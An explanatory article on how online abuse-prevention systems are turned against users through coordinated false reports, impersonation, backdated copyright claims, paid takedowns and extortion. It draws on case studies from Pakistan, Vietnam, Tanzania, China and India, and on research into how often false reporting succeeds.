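# How abuse-prevention systems are turned against the people they protect

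## What does it mean for a safety system to be turned against its users?

Social networks, messaging apps, games and AI services all have abuse-prevention systems to stop harm among their users. These systems include report buttons, software that scans posts for likely violations, reviewers who decide what to take down, records of who did what, and penalties and appeals. Services have good reason to run them. *SoK*, a review of research on online hate and harassment by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, draws on a three-year survey of 50,000 people in 22 countries, in which an average of 48% had experienced some form of online abuse.

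The same powers can hurt the people they exist to protect. A group can file false complaints until a service bans someone who broke no rule. A company can collect a phone number for security and later use it for something else. In both cases the system does roughly what its designers built it to do, but to the wrong person or for the wrong purpose. This differs from evasion, in which an abuser makes the system fail, for example by misspelling a slur to get past a filter. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) recounts that the researcher Fiore-Silfvast was already describing organised flagging as "user-generated warfare" in 2012.

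### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose that a user, call her Ana, posts a video about how her former manager treated the staff, and somebody reports it as harassment.

The person who reports content has the first influence over what happens, and reporting takes little effort. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who flag content. One of them described the usual sequence as opening a menu, picking a reason, sending it, getting a thank-you message and waiting. Reports of illegal content call for more detail under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022). Services must make room for an explanation, the exact address of the item, usually a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The Act's article on notices doesn't require anyone to check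 that the name is real. National regulators can also grant "trusted flagger" status to organisations with proven expertise, and platforms must then give those organisations' notices priority.

Detectors often flag content that no user has reported. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its software checks posts when people publish them and removes most violating content before any user complains. The people who write the rules and label the training examples shape what the software flags. Private messages are different because scanning them automatically would mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* that user reports remain the main way to discover problems there.

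Reports and automatic flags then put items in a queue for review. Meta's software ranks these items by how much harm they could do, how fast people are sharing them, and how likely they are to break a rule. Outsiders can affect how fast a post spreads. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed "liked" offensive posts on purpose, believing that a viral post would draw more flags and a faster review. Personal contacts can also help get a post reviewed. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes an Instagram account that posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed the threats only after she complained to people she knew at the company.

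A human may never look at Ana's video. When Meta's software can assess a reported item, it decides by itself whether to act on the report. People who review reports depend on the evidence they receive. Wang and colleagues interviewed five moderators and seven users of Discord, a chat service on which volunteers police most communities. One moderator said that for disputes in direct messages, the team usually asked both sides for screenshots and usually did nothing if neither would send any. Screenshots are easy to forge, since anyone can copy another user's name and picture and stage the conversation. A decision can also affect later cases, because Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its detectors. One mistake among millions hardly affects the training, but many mistakes in the same direction might.

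If the decision goes against Ana, the service may remove the video, or restrict or close her account. On Meta's platforms, a violation can also add a strike that lasts a year. Meta closes an account after enough strikes, or immediately if a violation is serious enough. A person who got two or three of Ana's posts wrongly removed last spring has therefore already brought her closer to a ban. The Digital Services Act requires the platform to give her a statement of reasons, but the statement identifies the reporter only where strictly necessary.

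The service may keep the video, the complaint, the strike and the reporter's identity. At this stage, the people with influence are the staff who can search these records and anyone who can persuade or compel them to. In many Discord communities, a bot copies edited and deleted messages into a channel for moderators. A moderator told Wang and colleagues about a user who accidentally posted a gift link, deleted it, and then had to ask the moderators to delete it from their log too. The Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to inform the authorities, unprompted, when it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

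EU law gives Ana at least six months to appeal, free of charge, and forbids the platform from deciding the appeal by software alone. She can then take the case to an independent dispute body, though its decision does not bind the platform. The person who reported her has the same rights and can appeal if the platform leaves the video up. The process can look much worse in practice than in the statute. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments from around the world, many from people who said they could not appeal a ban or had never learned the reason for it.

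### Three routes to harm, and two things that resemble them

The simplest method is false input, in which someone gives the system false information about a genuine item. Ana's former manager asks twenty friends to report her video as harassment, and the service removes it. A network in Vietnam did this to government critics on a much larger scale.

A safety system can be turned against its users without anyone lying, when someone takes information that a service collected for safety and uses it for another purpose. Privacy scholars call this function creep. Suppose Ana reports a threat and gives her phone number so that the safety team can reach her. A year later, the sales department searches the safety records for users who have been criticising an advertiser, and calls her. The conversation logs that AI companies keep to catch misuse carry the same risk.

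Framing makes an innocent party look guilty. For example, the manager guesses Ana's password and posts banned images from her account so that the detector flags her.

Ana could also lose her video without anybody turning the system against her. She repeats the insults that the manager shouted at her, and a detector might mistake them for her own, which would be an honest error. Or the service might forbid users to name an employer in any complaint, and a reviewer might apply the rule exactly as written. In that case the rule is unjust, and neither better evidence nor a more accurate detector would help her.

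Thomas and colleagues classify these attacks a little differently. They group false flags and doctored evidence as "false reporting", because in both cases the attacker deceives an authority whose job is to protect people, and they treat impersonation as a separate class. But it matters to anyone designing a defence whether the deception is in the report or in the evidence. A careful reviewer who watches Ana's video can see that it harasses nobody. After the break-in, the same reviewer finds real banned images in Ana's real account, and needs to know who posted them to clear her.

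Cryptography can settle part of that question. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) presents a protocol for encrypted messaging, where the company cannot read the original conversation. It lets moderators verify the contents of reported messages and how they follow from one another. This deals with forged screenshots but would not deal with stolen passwords, because messages sent from a hijacked account would pass the same verification.

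The categories are hard to tell apart from outside. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted any. They could be victims of framing or of a detector's mistake, and some may not be telling the truth. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts and used them. They describe something close to framing, although a hijacker may simply have wanted an account to use. The comments are evidence that many users feel wronged and cannot find out why they were banned, but they don't establish how many of the bans were wrong or who caused them.

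### Why attackers like these systems

People who file false reports risk far less than the people they target. Filing a report takes a minute or so and, in most places, carries no fee or penalty. On Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, users could report an item in a few steps and faced no penalty for a wrong report. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) suggests that the site may not have wanted to discourage honest reports. The Digital Services Act does require platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, but the suspension is temporary and comes only after a warning, and a determined person can often open a new account. False reporting is also difficult to treat as a criminal offence, according to SHARE CERT, a Serbian digital-security team. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses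 for Social Media Platforms* (Hakami, Shafin and colleagues, 2025) proposes making false reports cost money by charging a fee that reporters get back if the complaint proves valid.

People who wrote to the Oversight Board described how targets lost friends, followers and business contacts, and how their mental health and finances suffered.

Opacity also helps attackers, because a target who does not know what the accusation was can hardly answer it. Attackers face the same opacity, but they can try again with a different complaint. A Discord moderator told Wang and colleagues that the team informs punished users that they have broken a rule but does not identify the message. The Oversight Board found that one of Meta's public pages set a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten.

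The service sends the ban notice, so the target blames the service, and the person who sent the report usually stays hidden. One flagger in the study by Zhang and colleagues said that a platform had suspended the accounts of her friends and colleagues after hostile users reported them for spam or some other invented offence. She concluded that people can use flags as a weapon against marginalised groups. Her account is second-hand, and none of the 25 interviewees admitted to misusing flags themselves.

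Most reports are probably honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* compared the number of reports that each user sent and received with the number that human inspectors upheld. The figures were closely correlated, which suggests that people mostly used the system in good faith. However, a campaign against a handful of people would barely affect a correlation across a whole site, and a lie that fooled the inspectors counts as a valid report.

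### False positives and the base rate

Even with no attacker anywhere, a system that searches a large population for rare offenders will accuse many innocent people. A false positive is an innocent item or person that the system flags as violating. A true positive is a real violator that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items or users that really are violating, and precision is the share of flagged ones that really are:

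precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Number of users | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 99% | 99 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

Precision is 99 ÷ 1,099, or about 9%. Ten out of every eleven people on the list have done nothing wrong, even though the detector has judged 99.9% of all users correctly. This happens because innocent users far outnumber abusers, and the detector has a small chance of wrongly flagging each of them. If 1 user in 100 were abusive, the same detector would flag 9,900 abusers and 990 innocent users, and its precision would be 91%. At the original base rate, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to about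 0.01%, for even half the people on the list to be abusers.

For this reason, an error rate alone gives little indication of how many innocent people a system accuses. The Digital Services Act requires services to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but readers cannot calculate the precision without also knowing the base rate. Services must also publish how many decisions they reverse after a complaint, which is a useful check but leaves out everyone who never complained.

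User reports normally ease the problem. People tend to report things that look bad to them, so violations are much more common among reported items than among all items, and a reviewer with the same error rate does less damage. False reports undo this advantage. For example, in a queue of 1,000 reports, of which 800 are valid, a reviewer who upholds 95% of the valid reports and 5% of the invalid ones makes 760 correct removals and 10 wrong ones. If a hostile group adds 4,000 reports about innocent posts and the reviewer checks them all just as carefully, the correct removals stay at 760 and the wrong ones rise to 210.

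## How do coordinated false reports remove innocent people?

The 200 extra wrong removals in that queue would all fall on people the hostile group had chosen. This is mass false reporting, in which people coordinate complaints to get a person or post removed when no rule was broken. They use the same buttons and forms as everyone else, and the service carries out the removal for them.

### How an attack works

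Attackers choose a target first and then look for a rule to accuse them of breaking, whereas honest users report a post because they think it breaks a rule. Attackers tend to choose targets who need an account to reach the public or earn a living, such as activists, newsrooms or comedians, because even a short suspension hurts them.

The rule that false reporters cite matters because services punish some violations faster than others. A complaint that a post is rude may bring no action, but complaints about impersonation, fake accounts or copyright often bring a quick response because delay can harm a victim or expose the company to a lawsuit. These complaints are also hard to judge from the post alone. Watching Ana's video wouldn't tell a reviewer whether she filmed it or whether the account belongs to her.

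Next, the attackers coordinate their complaints. A burst of complaints can look like public alarm, and each one gives the service another chance to make a mistake. The reviewer in the earlier example wrongly upholds 5% of invalid reports. If friends of Ana's former manager report forty different posts of hers, the reviewer will remove two on average and has an 87% chance of removing at least one, assuming the mistakes are independent. Forty reports about the same post would help the attackers less, because a service can merge them into one decision. On a platform that counts strikes, attackers can get the account closed even if the reviewer rejects most of their reports.

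The attackers also rely on nobody looking carefully. They don't need a convincing case if the decision is automated or a reviewer with a long queue spends only a few seconds on the complaint.

### Pakistan: volunteers with lists

On 31 August 2020 Facebook removed 453 Facebook accounts, 107 Instagram accounts, 103 pages and 78 groups operated from Pakistan. According to Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), the vast majority took part in coordinated reporting of people and posts that criticised Pakistan's government or supported India. Facebook attributed the network to individuals in Pakistan and did not accuse the state of running it.

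Facebook had shared part of the network with researchers at Stanford University a few days earlier. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald and colleagues, 2020) traced the reporting back to May of that year and found that religion mattered as much as politics. The network targeted people it saw as critics of Islam or of Pakistan's government and army, along with members of the Ahmadi community, a religious minority. One group said its aim was the "complete elimination" of blasphemers and other enemies of Islam.

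The leaders of each team chose targets in private groups, one of which had only three members. They then posted the lists in larger groups, with direct links to Facebook's reporting form. A single post could list up to 80 profiles to report. Members usually accused the targets of hate speech or of running a fake account. One team instructed its members to report only what the administrators had approved, to write "Done" afterwards, and to use fake accounts.

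Some members also used a browser extension that filed reports automatically. It had more than 2,000 users, and its developer promoted it as a tool against "anti-Islamic" and "anti-Pakistani" accounts. Its extension store page included a warning against malicious use and a statement that Facebook's own screening would limit any abuse.

Grossman and colleagues found no sign that ordinary members received any concrete benefit. The members seem to have taken part out of patriotism and religious duty, so many of them probably didn't regard their reports as false. An atheist's page looks like hate speech to someone who thinks atheism is hateful, and a penalty for lying would not deter a person who believes the report is true.

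About 1.1 million accounts belonged to the network's groups, but this is weak evidence of how many people filed reports. The most popular group had over 300,000 members and was named after an Indian paramilitary force. The researchers could not work out why the network had Indian military fan groups.

It is also unclear how much damage the network did. Its organisers boasted of more than 200 successes, and the researchers found 208 reported profiles that were no longer online, but they could not show that the reports had caused this. Many of the missing accounts appeared to have broken Facebook's rules anyway by using deliberately insulting fake names. One member reported a well-known human rights activist, who kept his account. The network's lists could also put people in physical danger. They named supposed blasphemers to large groups of hostile strangers, and people accused of blasphemy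 are a major target of religious violence in Pakistan.

### Vietnam: impostors who reported the originals

Meta announced on 1 December 2021 that it had removed a network in Vietnam. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), its members had falsely reported activists and other public critics of the Vietnamese government, sending hundreds and in some cases thousands of complaints against their targets. In the announcement, Meta did not say how many accounts it had removed or who had organised them.

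The Pakistani teams told their members to hide behind fake accounts, but the Vietnamese network mainly used authentic and duplicate ones. A platform that looked only for fake accounts would have missed part of the Vietnamese network.

Many operators also kept fake accounts that posed as a particular activist, then reported the activist's real account as the fake one, according to a passage of Meta's report quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*. According to a fuller excerpt reproduced by Hack Liberty, which hosts a catalogue of online manipulation techniques, the operators often changed the name and gender on their fake accounts to match the next target, and impersonation was among their most common accusations.

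Cloning the target's account works because it supplies evidence for a false impersonation complaint. Without the clone, a reviewer would see only one ordinary account and an unsupported claim. Instead, the reviewer has to decide which of two accounts with the same name and face is real, after reading a complaint that the target's account is the fake. That complaint looks exactly like one from a real victim of impersonation.

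Nguyen Van Dai, the founder of a Vietnamese democracy group, told Radio Free Asia that abusers had got his account suspended five times since the start of 2021, for about a month each time. That adds up to nearly half of the period. He blamed mass reporting, and his claim fits Meta's description of the network, though Meta did not publicly link his suspensions to it.

VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists* recounts that Facebook had already removed a separate Vietnamese group of this kind in July 2021. The group, called "E47", mobilised its members to report posts they disliked. Its name resembles that of Force 47, a pro-government online army whose existence Hanoi has admitted, but a similar name doesn't prove a connection. After Meta removed the later network in December, the Vietnamese army's newspaper said the removed accounts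 had opposed the government, the reverse of what Meta had said.

Meta (2022) described removing a network in Russia that had tried to silence people in Ukraine and Russia by repeatedly reporting them for invented violations.

### Tanzania: stolen posts with false dates

Twitter suspended 268 accounts that supported the Tanzanian government and had used copyright complaints against activists. Stanford Internet Observatory's *The New Copyright Trolls* explains how the operators copied text or images from tweets by critics of the ruling party and posted them on WordPress sites, with altered dates that made the copies look older than the tweets. Fake accounts posing as Tanzanians or South Africans then complained to Twitter that the activists had stolen the material.

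Nobody has shown that the government ran the operation. Twitter said many of the network's African personas had previously been Russian ones, which suggests that the organisers had hired help in a Russian-speaking country.

The accounts had an average of nine followers, and 166 had none. A propaganda campaign would have failed with so few followers, but an account can file complaints without any. Twitter removed posts and suspended at least two activists, both of whom later got their accounts back.

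Anyone who had checked the source code before acting on the complaint could have spotted the forgery. One page was dated 27 September, 2:19 pm, but according to its source code it was last edited at 2:21 pm on 2 October. The operator had apparently created the page on 2 October and changed the day but not the time. The digital rights group Access Now had observed false reporting in Tanzania in October 2020, and the BBC had reported on it that December, a year before Twitter announced the suspensions.

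### Why copyright complaints work so well

The Tanzanian operators used an American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A company that hosts users' posts avoids liability for their copyright violations under this law if it removes the material quickly after a proper complaint. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A host could owe damages to a film's owner for wrongly keeping a stolen copy online, but it faces little legal risk from a user whose innocent video it removes in good faith, so its cheapest policy is to remove material before checking whether the complaint is valid.

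The number of complaints also pushes companies to accept them without careful review. Instagram removed hundreds of thousands of items a month over copyright, according to TorrentFreak (2023), and studying each complaint carefully would take an enormous staff. Many of the complaints are presumably valid, so a company that trusts them will usually be right, which is also why false ones go unnoticed.

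A person who contests a DMCA complaint must give their name, address and telephone number and accept a court's jurisdiction. The host passes this counter-notice to the claimant and must then wait at least ten business days before restoring the material. An article on techyes describes people who used YouTube's version of this procedure to find out where the owners of small channels lived. At least one of the activists targeted in Tanzania depended on anonymity for safety. The attacker benefits whether such a person accepts the removal or reveals their address to contest it.

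The law offers some protection against false copyright claims. A claimant must declare under penalty of perjury that they represent the copyright owner, and a knowingly false claim can make them liable for damages. But to sue, the victim must first find out who the claimant is. Services could check claimants' identities before acting, although identity checks have their own dangers.

OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), from an international network of investigative reporters, quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a disinformation researcher at Citizen Lab. He thinks people underestimate this kind of attack because other users can see an army of bots posting insults but cannot see a copyright complaint. He also says that review systems accept claims on superficial evidence and leave the victims to disprove them.

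### Bans for sale

Some people sell false reporting as a service. By 2021, a customer could get an Instagram account of their choice banned for about $60, according to techyes' *Instagram scammers figured out a way to get paid for banning people*, which relays an investigation by the news site Motherboard. Like the Vietnamese network, the sellers made an account look like the target's and then reported the target. They often earned more by charging the victim to get the account back. The Vietnamese network advertised abusive services in its profiles, so political and commercial operators may sometimes be the same people.

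The sellers say they earn a lot. ProPublica found that one, who calls himself OBN, wrote that he had made about $300,000 from banning and unbanning pages. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage* reports that another man claimed to make more than $600,000 a month from his business, "Unlocked 4 Life". Both men benefit from appearing successful, so the figures may be inflated. The evidence that the trade exists is stronger. ProPublica established that OBN had got Meta to ban a range of influencers and entertainers, and the man behind "Unlocked 4 Life" faced a criminal complaint as well as Meta's lawsuit.

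OBN and others like him test Meta's systems and trade tips on what triggers a suspension. ProPublica also found that he sometimes framed people rather than falsely reporting them, by breaking into their accounts and posting offensive material.

The OCCRP investigation shows most clearly how takedowns are sold. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after three accounts claimed copyright over three of its videos. The videos were about the luxury handbags of a politician's wife, judges under sanctions, and a tax change that had helped a businessman with government links. A reporter wrote to one of the claimants, posing as a customer who wanted a media outlet's videos removed. The claimant replied almost at once and asked for a link so he could quote a price.

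He said his agency in India charged between $3,000 and $5,000, and confirmed that he had taken down Monitori's channel. When the reporter revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw the complaints for $380 a video. He said he couldn't name the client, who had come to him through another vendor, so Monitori still did not know who had paid to silence it.

YouTube restored the channel, but within days Facebook removed Monitori's page over another bogus claim, then restored it after Monitori objected. Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, temporarily lost its Instagram page in a similar way. One claim concerned a story about a presidential decree, and reporters traced the story's supposed owner to a video gamer in Pakistan.

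### Paying to have a complaint withdrawn

Extortionists attack accounts on their own initiative and charge the owners to stop. Extortion through copyright reports goes back at least to July 2024, when *Scammers are weaponizing Meta’s copyright tool to extort Facebook and Instagram influencers* (Creative Collaboration, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report about it. Later that year, Air Mail (2024) described models who had paid up to $10,000 to recover their Instagram accounts. Some scammers offered to settle instead if the victim recommended them to her followers as experts in restoring accounts. One model followed a scammer's account on a friend's recommendation and lost her own account within the hour.

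In September 2026 the BBC reported a wave of these attacks on Instagram, based on interviews with creators and on messages from the people threatening them. Malwarebytes' *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (2026) explains that the attacks work because Meta has automated much of the complaint process and does not check who claimants are before it acts, even though only copyright owners and their representatives may file complaints. Repeated complaints can suspend an account or stop it from earning money. The claimant then contacts the owner, moves the conversation to an app such as Telegram, and demands payment.

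The BBC interviewed a man who runs Lost in Time History, an Instagram account with more than 1.5 million followers. *Instagram creators hit by ransom demands* (Truță, 2026) reports that he had received dozens of obviously fake complaints that year. When Instagram temporarily took his account down, he paid one claimant $50 in cryptocurrency because he expected an appeal to take longer. More complaints arrived almost immediately, and Instagram eventually stopped him from earning money on the platform. In another case, the claimant demanded $900.

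The extortionist is in effect selling a faster resolution than Meta's appeal process. A creator who expects an appeal to take weeks may lose far more than $50 while waiting, whereas few people would pay that much to avoid an appeal that took an hour. The extortionist can also replace a withdrawn complaint at no cost.

Meta told the BBC that its systems protect users against this kind of abuse. It restored the affected content and added protections to the accounts the BBC had asked about, but announced no general change.

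Court cases in India provide stronger evidence than the creators' own accounts, because Meta has admitted some of the facts. The Software Freedom Law Center in Delhi (SFLC.in) had heard the same story from several creators, and its *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) places their complaints in a larger trend of petitions before the Delhi High Court. In a case brought by Saurabh Maurya, who posts as "IITian Trader", Meta told the court that 13 copyright strikes against him were fake and that it had restored his account, according to Bar and Bench's *Can social media platforms suspend accounts based on copyright strikes?*. The judge decided to examine whether platforms may suspend accounts over such strikes at all.

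Other lawsuits describe a method much like the one in Tanzania. Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright* reports that two creators allege strangers copied their videos into old Facebook posts. The posts still showed their original dates, and the strangers allegedly then claimed to have published first. They allegedly used Rights Manager, a Meta tool that finds copies of a registered video and can block them.

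A third creator, Mohit Kumar, says scammers registered his videos in Meta's copyright protection tool while Meta rejected his three applications to use it. Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta’s copyright protection tool but not creators?* quotes the judge, who compared this to "giving the key to the robber". Meta said it had reversed the fraudulent strikes against Kumar and had never suspended his accounts.

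### What targets lose, and why appeals come too late

Creators lose income first. One told the BBC that brands had given their contracts to others while he waited for Meta to resolve the complaints. Pushkar Raj Thakur, a financial educator and one of the two creators who complained of backdated copies, puts his losses at about 20 million rupees in followers, sponsorships and goodwill, a claim made in a lawsuit that no court has tested.

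Other losses depend on which rule the attacker chose. A copyright strike suggests carelessness, but an accusation of child abuse can frighten people badly. BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* draws on more than 500 people who contacted the broadcaster about suspended accounts, many of them wrongly accused of breaking Meta's rules on child sexual abuse. They described confusion, fear and anger. As with the bans described to the Oversight Board, nobody has shown that false reports caused these suspensions, but an innocent person falsely reported under that rule would face the same accusation.

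An appeal can restore a post too late for it to matter. A complaint can take effect within hours, while an appeal may take weeks. A report about a coming election is of little use after the vote, and an activist suspended during a protest has lost the audience that mattered by the time the account returns. For a political attacker, silencing someone for a month may be enough, even if the platform later apologises.

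Going to court doesn't make the process quick either. In late May 2026 a judge asked Meta what it was doing about the misuse of its tools against Thakur. His lawyer complained that the removals were still going on, according to the Delhi High Court's order of 1 July in *Pushkar Raj Thakur versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026). Meta then promised not to remove his videos over copyright strikes before the next hearing, and to restore the deleted ones once he supplied their web addresses. In July the broadcaster TV Today got Meta to agree to reverse two strikes, and the court gave Meta up to a month to do so, according to IPRMENTLAW's *Weekly Highlights (July 20-26, 2026)* (2026).

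A successful appeal also reverses only one decision, and the attacker can try again. To stop the attacker, the victim has to identify them, which usually takes a court order. In the case of Neeraj Joshi, the other creator who complained of backdated copies, the Delhi High Court (2026) gave Meta three weeks to hand over the subscriber details and internet addresses behind the complaints against Joshi. Those details may identify a real person, or they may only give another false name.

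Some victims appeal to the public instead. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies YouTube creators who publish videos about the claims against them, and describes such public complaints as one of the main ways creators challenge the platform's power. A public appeal requires an audience, which a person can't reach if their only large account is suspended.

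## How often does false reporting work?

Facebook, Twitter and outside researchers exposed the campaigns in Pakistan, Vietnam and Tanzania, and the Indian creators went to court over their losses. These cases prove that false reports can get innocent people removed, but they can't show how often this happens, because the public doesn't hear about campaigns that moderators quickly dismiss.

The highest success rates come from China. Elsewhere the evidence is thinner and mixed, and nobody has measured a rate that holds across platforms. Any rate also depends on whether success is counted per post or per report. If 100 people report one innocent post and the platform removes it, the success rate is 100% per post but 1% per report.

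### Organised reporting in China

Fans of Chinese pop stars run "anti-smear" groups on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, to get criticism of their idols taken down. The groups work in public, so they are unusually easy to study. For *Let's report our rivals*, Zhao and Chen (2023) collected all the public posts of 230 anti-smear accounts up to July 2021 and interviewed seven fans who had taken part.

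Fans send links to an account, which publishes them as a daily task and often specifies which reason to select on Weibo's reporting form. Each task lists about eight links on average. Fans report them, then "check in" with a comment, and a typical task gets about 350 comments. The groups expel members who skip tasks and give the most active ones priority for events. All seven interviewees said that over time they had stopped caring much about what they were reporting. One said the targets included people who had only made objective criticisms.

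The groups mostly recommended the vaguest reasons on the form, "harmful information" and "unclassified". Zhao and Chen infer that many of the posts broke no specific rule. This is plausible, but nobody checked the posts.

The researchers estimate from check-ins that these 230 accounts produced more than 70 million reports in the busiest month. According to Chinese government figures they cite, Weibo accepts only about ten million cases a month. Weibo may merge or discard most duplicates, or some fans may check in without reporting anything.

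Zhao and Chen sampled 100 reported links for each day since 2016, tried to open them in July 2021, and counted each dead link as a successful report. This gives an upper limit, because users also hide their own posts and Weibo removes posts for other reasons. They put the maximum at 30 million posts and 15 million accounts in one month, but these totals probably count the same targets many times. At about 350 check-ins per call, 70 million check-ins would mean about 200,000 calls. At eight links per call, that is only about 1.6 million links.

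The study offers modest support for the idea that more reports make removal more likely. In every year except the first, dead links had slightly more check-ins on average than surviving ones. This difference doesn't prove that the extra reports caused the removals.

The success rate also fell over the years while the number of reports grew. Weibo may have learned to discount the campaigns. The method could explain part of the fall, since a link reported in 2016 had five years to disappear for any reason, while a link reported in June 2021 had a few weeks. Many of the groups went quiet after the Chinese government began a crackdown on fan culture in 2021, so the figures may not describe Weibo today.

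*How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, an article by Zhang, Xu and Liu in *The China Quarterly*, reports a much higher figure from a county-level internet control office in eastern China. The researchers did three months of fieldwork there in the summer of 2022, observing the office's daily work and interviewing 42 current and former staff members.

The office had seven permanent employees and no authority to order a platform to delete anything, so its staff used the report button from their personal accounts, like any other user. Their reports often failed because platforms gave less weight to accounts that kept filing reports without a valid reason. When the researchers arrived, the staff were delighted to use the researchers' phones, because the platforms had no reason yet to distrust the accounts on them.

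The office's solution was a chat group of nearly 100 people, most of them borrowed from other government offices, who all reported the same post within a short time. One officer said that if enough people reported a post together, it didn't matter which reason they selected, because the platform would skip its review and remove the post.

One of the team's weekly summaries listed 301 targeted posts, of which platforms had removed 286, or 95%. Zhang and colleagues write that such rates were typical. They estimate that the team sent several thousand reports to target the 301 posts. If the team sent 3,000, it achieved fewer than one removal for every ten reports.

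Many of the targets were clearly harmless, such as videos of teenagers smoking at school and complaints about house prices. The case is therefore stronger evidence of successful false reporting than the Weibo study, in which some of the dead links may have led to real abuse.

However, the 95% comes from the team's own records, and the office was under pressure to outperform its neighbours. Members did have to send a screenshot of the platform's reply after each removal, which would have made the number harder to invent. The office also preferred to act before a post spread. When a hospital scandal produced 5,226 critical messages in 24 hours, an officer said they could do nothing.

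It is unclear whether ordinary users could match this rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success partly to the office's connections with platforms, but also write that the platforms did not know the accounts belonged to officials. Chinese platforms may also be especially quick to remove a post that dozens of people accuse of threatening social stability. Platforms in other countries would face less risk from leaving it up.

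### What creators and toolmakers say

In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed social media creators who had been mass reported. They had few places to turn for help afterwards, and the attacks could restrict their access to the platform's own support. The interviews show how an attack harms someone, but they can't show how many attacks fail because everyone interviewed had been targeted.

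A creator can also be right that a removal was a mistake but wrong about what caused it. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021) describes a gamer, Allen Polyakov, who lost videos of himself playing Fortnite because TikTok had classified them as nudity or sexual activity. He won most of his appeals, so TikTok evidently agreed that it had made mistakes. Polyakov blamed mass reporting, and he had better grounds than most creators, because people had boasted in his live streams about reporting him. But TikTok's software might have misclassified the videos without any reports, and trolls could have taken credit for the error.

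The people who write mass-reporting software disagree about whether it works. One, who said he was a 14-year-old from Denmark, told the newspaper that his program could only speed up the removal of videos that broke the rules. Another thought that, at worst, an innocent user would be unable to post for a few minutes before TikTok lifted the block. A third, a programmer from Kurdistan, said his tool had removed innocent videos until TikTok fixed the bug it exploited. He normally sold the tool for $50, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Two academics the newspaper consulted thought such tools might work, or might once have worked, but would need constant attention.

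If the third programmer is right, a success rate can collapse as soon as a company fixes one fault. An 18-year-old who had used such tools said they could take down almost anything that wasn't "insanely popular". The Chinese officials had also found widely shared material hard to remove. The two accounts are independent, which makes it somewhat more believable that popularity limits what false reporting can remove.

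TikTok said in 2021 that mass reporting neither triggers automatic removal nor makes its moderators more likely to remove a post. The company has the records to know this, but it also has an interest in saying so. Even if the statement is accurate, false reports could work. The first report may send an innocent video to a moderator who would otherwise never have seen it, and that moderator may remove it by mistake.

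Honest reports often achieve nothing. Zhong, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *The Report Button is Just for Decoration*, interviewed 19 YouTube creators about how they deal with hate and harassment. The creators reported offensive content, but they didn't find the report feature useful and mostly relied on other tools. Their experience suggests that platforms don't remove whatever users report, although one creator reporting a comment is a weaker test of this than a hundred people reporting it together.

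### Do reports usually match real violations?

The main evidence that user reports tend to agree with inspectors' decisions comes from Yahoo Answers. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* covers 1.5 million active users and 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013. The correlation between the number of reports a user received and the number inspectors upheld was 0.90 for questions and 0.87 for answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For the reports a user sent, the correlation with the number upheld was 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers.

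The high correlations show that users with many reports against them also tended to have many valid ones, but they don't measure what share of the reports was false. If exactly half of the reports against every user were false, a user with ten reports would have five valid ones, a user with 100 would have 50, and the correlation would still be a perfect 1.

The site's suspensions give a better idea of how much the number of reports mattered. Of the 1% of users whose questions were reported most, Yahoo suspended about 52%. About 40% of the users it suspended had never been reported. Yahoo evidently didn't suspend users based only on how many reports they had. A platform that checks reports with software, or hardly checks them, might get very different results.

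Quint et al. (2026) studied who files reports and why. They surveyed 699 people who had reported possibly illegal content to REspect!, a German organisation that passes such material on to the police, and compared them with 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population. The people who had reported content were more often men than women, better educated, much more politically active and markedly further to the left. Half had attended a protest in the past year.

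When asked why they report content in general, 35% of respondents named civic duty and 19% named advocacy for a cause. In 39% of cases, the content had targeted a group they did not belong to, and in 18% it had attacked them personally. A small group of frequent reporters filed a disproportionate share of the reports.

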